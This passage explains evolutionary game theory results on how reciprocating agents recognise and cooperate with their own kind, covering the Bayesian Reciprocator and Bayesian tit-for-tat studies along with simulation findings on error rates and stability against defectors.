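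Cooperators have to distinguish each other from defectors fairly accurately, especially while cooperators are rare. Suppose they always recognize each other but mistake a defector for a cooperator with probability e. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, they do at least as well as defectors only if e is at most x/(1 + x). That limit is one in three when half the population cooperates and one in eleven when a tenth does. Defectors would also benefit from faking any visible mark of cooperators, so it may be safer to judge players by what they do.

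### The Bayesian Reciprocator

In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues designed an agent that recognizes its own kind from behaviour. The *Bayesian Reciprocator* values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff, multiplied by the probability that the other is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

value = own payoff + Σ (other's payoff × probability that the other is the same type).

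In the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be of its own type. It initially gives this a probability of exactly 1/2, so it is indifferent and chooses at random. If cooperating raised the other player's payoff by more than 2, the agent would start by cooperating.

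After each move, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, taking into account what the other player believed at the time. For example, if Alice refuses to help Bob when he has done nothing wrong, her refusal suggests that she is selfish. If Bob had just refused to help her, she may be a Reciprocator who now thinks he is selfish. If she helps him even after he refused to help her, she is probably an unconditional altruist.

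Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in two kinds of evolutionary simulation. In the first, no two interactions were alike. In each, one player chose among randomly generated ways of helping others at a cost to itself, or did nothing. Each population had ten players, who were Reciprocators, selfish players or altruists. At each step, one player copied another, usually a high earner, or occasionally switched to a random type.

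When players made mistakes 2.5 per cent of the time, selfish players were the most common type if pairs met once or twice, and reciprocators were the most common if pairs met at least three times. With nine meetings, reciprocators outcompeted selfish players at any error rate below 30 per cent.

They could also succeed if no pair met twice, provided that enough players saw each interaction. Mistakes in observing did more harm than mistakes in acting. When everybody watched every interaction, cooperation survived with more than 20 per cent of actions going wrong, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of actions. Observers who have seen different things form different opinions of a player, while each assumes that the others share its opinion.

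The second kind of simulation used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with populations of 100. The rivals were permanent defection, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, a more generous tit-for-tat, Pavlov, an extortion strategy, and Forgiver, which stops cooperating only after being exploited and then resumes. Permanent defection was the most common strategy among these rivals, except when mistakes were rare, games were long and cooperation was very beneficial. When the Reciprocator was added, it became the most common in nearly every setting. Cooperation among its rivals broke down at error rates above 10 per cent, while the Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate. It treats a single defection as weak evidence, and is more likely to attribute it to error when it is already confident in its partner.

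The Reciprocator sometimes values another player's payoff as well as its own. In a last round, it will give up 1 unit of its own payoff to help a partner it trusts, whereas a causal agent that cares only about its own payoff would defect. But once the Reciprocator has identified an unconditional cooperator, it stops valuing that player's payoff and defects, as PrudentBot does.

The simulations favour the Reciprocator in two ways. Its prior includes every type in the tournament, so the prior always contains a grain of truth. The selfish players also maximize only their immediate payoff. A selfish agent that planned ahead could cooperate for most of a long game and defect near the end. Such an agent could fake the Reciprocator's behaviour for as long as doing so benefited it, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that nobody can fake this behaviour without adopting it. The results therefore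 show that the Reciprocator does better than several simple strategies, but they don't show that valuing others' payoffs does better than careful self-interest.

### Copying the opponent's inferred strategy

*Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) studies Bayesian players that learn how an opponent behaves but do not look for a best reply. The opponents are *reactive* players, which cooperate with one probability after the other player cooperates and another after the other player defects. The Bayesian player estimates these two probabilities and adopts them as its own, which Patra and colleagues call Bayesian tit-for-tat. A less reciprocal version cooperates less often than its estimates suggest, and a more generous version more often.

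Each version faced 2,601 reactive strategies one at a time, rather than in a tournament with many rivals, over 700 rounds, with results averaged over 10,000 trials. The model has no separate errors, but the reactive players' random choices make their behavior hard to interpret. Patra and colleagues then asked which strategies were *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that a population using one would keep out a small number of players using the other. They set δ at 0.75 or 0.99, and the benefit of cooperation at 2 or 10 times its cost. A ratio of 2 gives the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 with 1 subtracted from each.

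In very large populations, the success of the Bayesian players depended on these settings.

- With a ratio of 2 and a δ of 0.75, Bayesian tit-for-tat kept out fairly cooperative rivals, but permanent defectors could invade it. With a higher ratio or δ, neither could invade the other.
- With a ratio of 2, the less reciprocal version kept out a wider range of rivals. It lost much of this advantage at a ratio of 10, when missed cooperation became more expensive.
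- The generous version was easy to exploit when the ratio and δ were low. When both were high, it did well against rivals that were much likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

A player that maximized its own expected payoff would use the same estimates differently. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability a after cooperation and b after defection. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(a − b). The maximizer therefore cooperates only if δ(a − b) is at least 1/2. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, it always defects and gets 2.6 a round in the long run, while a player that copies those probabilities gets about 1.9.

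A strategy that earns the most against each fixed opponent can still do poorly in a population, where players also meet their own kind. Two payoff maximizers that expect defection from each other get 1 a round. Patra and colleagues roughly estimate that, when players are very patient, two Bayesian tit-for-tat players average about 1.5. A permanent defector also averages about 1.5 against one of them, so by this estimate Bayesian tit-for-tat is, at this ratio, right at the threshold for keeping defectors out.
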